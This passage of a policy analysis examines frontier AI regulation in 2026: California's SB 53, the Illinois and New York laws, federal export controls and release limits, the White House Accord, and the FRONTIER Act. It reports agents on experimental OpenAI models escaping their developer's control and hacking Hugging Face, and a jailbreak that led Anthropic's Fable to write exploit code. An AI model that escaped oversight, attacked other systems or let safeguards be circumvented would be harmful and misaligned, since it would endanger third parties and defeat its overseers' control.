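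The state can, however, penalise Alder for breaking its own rules, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If Alder's framework promises that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons, and Alder releases one without that test, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The release would have been lawful if Alder had never made the promise. If Alder also stated publicly that the test had taken place, that could be a second violation, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

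The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise Alder to promise as little as possible. Alder can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. As the act is worded, Alder could drop the outside test on 28 February, release the model on 1 March, and explain the change on 30 March. Customers, journalists and employees might object, but the state would have little to enforce.

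The penalty is also small for the companies that face it. Large developers have revenue of more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. The total could be higher, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations that last for weeks or affect several models. S. 2938 would impose a fine of at least $1 million for each day a violation continued.

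### The first year of enforcement

OpenAI provides the clearest test so far of whether a company's documents match its promises. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused the company of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign each model a tier from one to three for each risk, with corresponding safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers in its next major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in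 September. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI did publish safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra, but under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The Midas Project complained that this policy does not assess loss of control, one of the four risks in the document OpenAI wrote for California. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and described the newer California document as an explanation of how its practices meet particular regulations.

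The accusation looks plausible on the text of the act. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the act requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework and of their results. A court might still accept the evaluations OpenAI published as close enough. One benefit of disclosure is that the Midas Project, a small non-profit, could find the discrepancy by comparing public documents. But the group cannot sue for the penalty, because the act reserves that power for the attorney general.

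The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to KQED, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own.

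California nevertheless said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the act, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A cyberattack could count as a realized catastrophic risk, but only at the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. A company's agents can therefore escape its control for days and break into another firm's servers without the company having to report the incident to the state.

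Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and the front page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, which both apply to businesses of every kind. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

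SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, and the remedies Bonta is seeking go well beyond that. The act leaves other laws in force, and a court order could restrict OpenAI's model testing more tightly than any disclosure duty could. But the state filed suit four months after the attack and must still prove its case.

In August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That fits the theory that established companies welcome regulation, but OpenAI also had an obvious reason to appear cooperative, because its models had attacked another firm a month earlier.

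Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, so the best way to judge it is by what the law requires. The basic report contains facts that any company selling a model already has. The framework, risk assessments and quarterly summaries require specialists, but the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. For them, the added cost probably comes mostly from legal review, record-keeping and the risk of a lawsuit. A new developer avoids most of this work until it has substantial revenue, so SB 53 is a much smaller barrier to entry than a licence that every company needs before it can start.

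### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in late 2025 and later amended it. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template and notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. A large developer should be able to reuse much of its paperwork across the three states. Illinois lawmakers estimated that these states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could avoid the laws by staying out of them.

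Illinois goes beyond disclosure by requiring an annual outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must be independent of the developer and check whether it has complied with the act. This would address one weakness of SB 53, because an auditor could compare a company's promises with its internal records as well as what it chose to publish. If OpenAI had needed such an audit in 2026, the missing risk tiers would have been an obvious thing to check.

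A clean audit would not mean that a model is safe, because an auditor could truthfully report that Alder followed its framework even if the framework permits dangerous releases. The developer also hires the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Guha and colleagues warned about. The audit is annual, so customers could use a new model for months before an auditor examines how the company prepared it.

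Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, so there will be no evidence on what they find or cost until at least 2028. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, says the duty to have a safety framework also begins in 2028. If the audits apply only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold, as the two laws' shared definitions suggest, they should burden established developers more than new ones. Congress could override all three state laws before the audits begin.

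### Whether disclosure is enough

Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 supported this criticism. A non-profit noticed that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing, and the victim of the July attack discovered it before the developer did. Newsom had conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that the governor should have signed the original one.

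Audits could help with verification, but they would not give the state power to stop a dangerous release. The maximum fine for one violation would be 0.1% of the damage from a $1 billion disaster. A company may still be careful because it fears lawsuits from victims or losing customers, but those pressures do not depend on SB 53 and are weakest when the company wrongly believes its model is safe.

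The main reply is that lawmakers do not yet know enough to write good safety standards. Ziosi and twelve others describe a dilemma in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risks, so that governments can check their claims and write better rules later. Several of the contributors have since taken related jobs, including one at Anthropic and one at the California office that receives incident reports.

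This argument should also appeal to supporters of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence needed standards first, and published frameworks give officials tests and danger thresholds to compare. Others defend disclosure for its flexibility. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

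It is still unclear how much evidence SB 53 will produce. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers must rely on annual reports, starting in January 2027, that combine and anonymise the incidents. The high threshold for reporting is a more serious problem, because failures that hurt nobody can reveal a danger before it kills people. Ziosi et al. want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen independent evaluation, both of which the legislature could do without creating a licence.

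Better reporting would help most if dangerous models tend to cause smaller accidents first. The July attack is some evidence that they do, since it alerted lawmakers to the risks of AI agents without any reported deaths. But a model that gives one person the means to start a pandemic might cause no smaller accident beforehand, and by the time a report reached the state, it would be too late to stop the release, which is the only measure that would have worked.

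## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government held back the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although no statute required developers to get permission before a release. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and White House officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The policy began to develop in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

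### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how strict and how compulsory its testing programme should be. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence agency, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can catch small but dangerous models. But because the threshold is also classified, a company has to ask whether its model is covered.

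Officials also had to design the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. Developers could give federal evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get it early to strengthen their defences. Developers could also help choose these partners. The public might wait more than 30 days, since the partners would get the model first.

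The order disclaimed mandatory licensing and preclearance in response to an existing controversy. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied that the order "expressly forbids the creation" of a new licensing regime, as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That overstates the disclaimer, which only prevents officials from treating one section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department already had power over exports, and used it ten days later.

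### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

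The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

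The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials often send such notices in private letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

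Using these powers to restrict access to an AI model was new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The second ground also concerns particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. Mayer Brown still saw a factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, given the models' reported abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Lutnick soon withdrew it, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

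On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5's users regained access on 1 July.

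By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, which stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI evaluators tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these steps the government required. When Lutnick granted the first exemption, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get it.

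If Anthropic's tests were right, the safety benefit was small, because attackers could get the same help from models already on the market. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot rule out that officials knew of something worse.

### OpenAI's limited preview

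OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An unnamed source said that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

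On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected each customer to need government approval. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

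The extra testing may have improved the model's safeguards, but a limit on customers could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it came from OpenAI's own tests. According to a Hugging Face analysis described in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), the attack began on 9 July, the day after the reported approval, and involved 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models.

### The unpublished framework

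The White House finished its voluntary framework by the early August deadline but declined to publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official argued that the government does not have to publicize a document just because it is unclassified. Officials had shown a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for comment. On 4 August they presented the final version to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies had to rely largely on memory.

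Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials encouraged them to wait until it was nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer would have to limit its own employees' access. These restrictions could reduce the danger of internal use for up to a month, but would not address risks that appear earlier in development.

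Officials and their supporters defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the document. The same day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

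### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's next step relied on the companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

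- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

Unlike the June restrictions, these checks also apply to training, but the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

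The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord suggests these standards might eventually become law. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of Trump's AI task force, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body. These companies know the technology well, but they would be writing rules that later competitors might have to follow. A standard that assumes a large internal audit department would be easier for all six signatories to meet than for a laboratory with 40 employees.

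On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed the first deadlines. Each company must form its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The companies should therefore have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins, but Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline.

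### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress. Officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The center concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but believes that together they do. Its argument depends heavily on timing. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it had reason to think the government could do the same to its models if it refused.

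Critics on the right use the same label. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

The administration describes its policy as voluntary cooperation, with occasional action against specific security risks. The June order disclaims licensing, no developer has to submit a model under the framework, and Lutnick withdrew the export controls after his department reassessed the risk. The source who explained the GPT-5.6 request to Axios denied that officials had suddenly become stricter, and said they simply treated models with such abilities this way. That explanation only partly supports the administration's case, because regularly reviewing every model above a certain capability before its release would closely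 resemble pre-approval.

One way to judge the dispute is to ask what a developer could lawfully do if officials never replied.

| Case | Could the developer lawfully go ahead? | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Not with foreign users or staff, unless it had a licence | 18 days, or 14 for some US users of Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Yes | 12 days until the reported approval |
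| A closed model under the August framework | Yes | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| A model from a company that signed the Accord | Yes | None |

Anthropic's models were under a real licence requirement, which in practice made them unavailable to everyone. The government first used the letter to halt sales of models already on the market, and Anthropic then needed permission to resume. OpenAI was legally free to launch, but the threat of a similar letter gave the government's request much of the force of an order.

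"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June, but it is less certain whether it became a lasting system. Two interventions within two weeks do not prove that officials will control every major release, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard to tell whether they will. The government may also have limited power over a company willing to fight in court, because the legal basis for the June letter was novel.

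The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked for a statutory framework and asked how a company could challenge a restriction. Several bills would put such controls into law.

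### What it meant for new developers

The government restricted two market leaders, which one would not expect from a policy designed to protect them. A threshold based on advanced capabilities applies to the leaders first. While Fable was unavailable, its customers could switch to competitors, including OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. Both delays were much shorter than the EPA's typical review of a new chemical. Anthropic could keep selling its other models during its delay, whereas a new company with a single product would have had nothing to sell.

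A newcomer that reached the frontier might also have waited longer. Anthropic had worked closely with the government for ten weeks by the time its controls ended, and Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before the limited launch. A company without such contacts might not know which official could approve its model, especially because several agencies share the work and the criteria are secret.

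There is little direct evidence on smaller developers, and none of the main accounts describes officials delaying or refusing a small company's model. Companies outside the August meeting did not know what the framework contained, and sources told Axios that many developers of less advanced systems would probably be left out. Semafor reported a concern that companies that had not been briefed might stay away because they knew too little about the process.

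Being left out of the review could help or hurt smaller developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that companies trying to catch up may face fewer obstacles if the review doesn't cover their models. But smaller and open-weight developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to be "government-approved". A hospital choosing between two similar models might pick the one that federal evaluators have examined, even if the other is just as safe. That advantage could persist without officials ever rejecting a competing model.

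The framework does not restrict open-weight models once they are public, though Mitchell reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption spares American open-weight developers a review, but it also covers the powerful Chinese models that worry US officials. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the process depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not care about. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. They cited a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's suspension, but one company's share price is weak evidence that customers switched.

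Limited releases can also affect competition among AI companies' customers. The roughly 20 companies approved for GPT-5.6 could start building products with it while their rivals waited. A new cybersecurity firm outside the group would have started at least 12 days behind, even though it had broken no rule and had no chance to apply under published criteria.

The main danger these events exposed was that officials might treat similar companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about a link to the company's dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. The government also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which weakens that suspicion but does not remove it, because OpenAI received a request before launch while Anthropic received a binding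 order after launch. The reason could be that Fable was already on sale. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model but approves one from a rival in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect.

High compliance costs can also keep out a small company, even if officials treat everyone alike. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic reassigned enough staff to double the number working on its safeguards, and outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them. It then trained a new classifier within about two weeks of the order. Anthropic chose to do much of this work, so the government was not responsible for all of it. But a start-up facing the same demand might not have the staff to respond, and the August framework would add secure facilities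 and restrictions on who could keep working on the model.

Favouritism and the cost of testing need different remedies. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make favouritism harder. Free government testing or lighter duties for small firms would reduce the cost, but would do little for a company whose application an official had decided to ignore.

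## The FRONTIER Act: outside audits and a power to halt

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which goes further than California's disclosure law but would not require developers to hold a licence. The bill is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require all frontier developers to publish reports and the biggest ones to hire outside assessors licensed by the government. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model in an emergency.

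### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. It sorts these developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, with affiliates' revenue and spending included.

| Tier | Threshold over 36 months | Main duties, on top of those in the rows above |
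|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, commission a yearly audit, report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

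A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that has spent $8 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model. California's SB 53 has a similar gap at a different threshold. If Alder has spent $2 billion over three years and earned $100 million, it would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53, which requires $500 million in revenue in a single year.

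Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the bill, argued that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Commerce officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them, which protects small developers from a gradual widening of the rules. But as with S. 2938, only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less compute.

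The incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, or any unauthorised access to its weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell below its threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model until it had filed a statement of its owners and contact details and paid a fee. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the bill gives officials no grounds for turning away a company whose filing is accurate and complete. The penalty for failing to file would be $10,000 a day. For most other violations, the maximum would be $1 million a day. S. 2938 makes $1 million a day the minimum, so a court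 could be more lenient with a small company under the FRONTIER Act.

### The rules due within 180 days

Much of the detail would come from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on three subjects:

- The minimum requirements for a safety framework.
- The licensing and oversight of IVOs.
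- How large a change to a model or a framework must be before it triggers new duties.

SB 53 doesn't rule out frameworks that permit dangerous releases, but the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could. The bill doesn't specify whether the Under Secretary could set a maximum level of risk.

The deadline is ambitious, because the Under Secretary would have to propose each rule, take public comments and consider them before issuing it. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gives a discouraging precedent in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

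### How an auditor would get a licence

To become an IVO, an organisation would submit a plan describing how it would measure risk, what corrections it would prescribe, how its methods would keep up with the technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The plan would have to ensure that the models the organisation assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

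This test is hard to apply. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such small probabilities well enough to settle the disagreement.

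Once hired, the IVO would examine the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only inside the company. This goes further than the compliance audit in Illinois. At least every six months the IVO would report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

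An unfavorable IVO report would not stop a release. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to make the changes an IVO recommends, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some of them compulsory. If the IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The developer would still choose its own assessor, but an IVO that risks losing its licence has a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing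 evidence.

### A developer that cannot find an auditor

If every very large developer needs an IVO and no IVO will accept a particular developer, the licensing system for IVOs could in effect become one for developers too. IVOs might be fully booked or unwilling to take a difficult client, and the bill does not oblige them to accept anyone.

The duty to retain an IVO would begin one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, or 90 days after a company enters the top tier, whichever is later. If no IVO were licensed, the duty would never begin. But a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every developer in the tier. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If all five qualified and no other IVO appeared, four of them could be breaking the law a year later because no IVO had room for them.

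Those four could probably still release their models. The bill expressly bans large developers from operating without registration, but not from operating without an IVO. The government could instead seek fines of up to $1 million a day or an injunction to ensure compliance. Over a year, the fines could reach $365 million, about 22% of the average annual revenue of a company that had just entered the top tier. A judge might order the company to stop work until it found an assessor, but would have little reason to do so if there were none to hire.

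Customers and investors might avoid a developer without an auditor, even though it would not strictly be unlicensed. The risk would fall on companies already large enough to challenge the market leaders, because a start-up would not need an IVO until it had earned more than $5 billion in three years. The middle tier's yearly audit requires a competent outsider, but not a licensed one. Congress could remove most of the problem by suspending the duty to hire an IVO for any company that shows it has tried and failed to do so.

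### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in SB 53, the scale of harm is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill treats a risk as imminent if the risk itself is present or impending, even if the disaster is not. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon arguably qualifies as soon as people can use it.

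If the Secretary wanted to stop Alder's model on 1 March, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order would bind Alder on receipt. Normally the Secretary would first have to warn Alder and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. Alder would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would need to show adequate evidence for the order. A decision would be due within 30 days of the request.

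The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, in mid-April. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last another 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

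Alder could not go to court until there was a final order, unless it had a constitutional claim. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was unlawful or unreasonable, but would not decide for itself whether the model was dangerous. A provisional order could therefore keep a company out of the market without ordinary court review for more than twice as long as the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days.

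The procedure would still be much more transparent than the one officials used in June. Each order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions if necessary. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the letter to Anthropic relied on export law and the danger of foreign intelligence services getting access. Officials could use those grounds again, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their reason.

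An order would cover the original model and any modified versions. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not others who had already downloaded the weights, so the Secretary would need to stop an open-weight model before publication. To do that, officials would have to learn of the danger in time. Only very large developers would have an IVO to warn them, so officials might know least about a model from a rich laboratory with few customers.

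### State laws and Trahan's revised version

The July bill would override state laws that impose new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. California might argue that obligations already in force are not "new" and so are not overridden. States also could not require outside approval, on catastrophic-risk grounds, before a model is trained or released, which would rule out a state licence for frontier developers. They could still enforce rules protecting children and laws that apply to every kind of business, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue.

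An earlier draft would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing any law aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

Supporters want one national standard instead of what Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called a "fifty-state patchwork". The three existing laws follow the same template, so they offer only modest support for this argument, though later laws may differ more. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

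Timing is a more practical problem. Discussing a different proposal, Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws before their federal replacement is ready, and the same could happen with the July bill. If it became law in March 2027, the override would apply immediately, but developers would not need a federal safety framework until March 2028. Rules for IVOs would be due in about September 2027. If the first IVO got its licence that December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one. In the meantime, companies could be free to stop following the frameworks they had published for California.

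The attack on Hugging Face led to calls for a stronger bill. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, sought to add language on containing models and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

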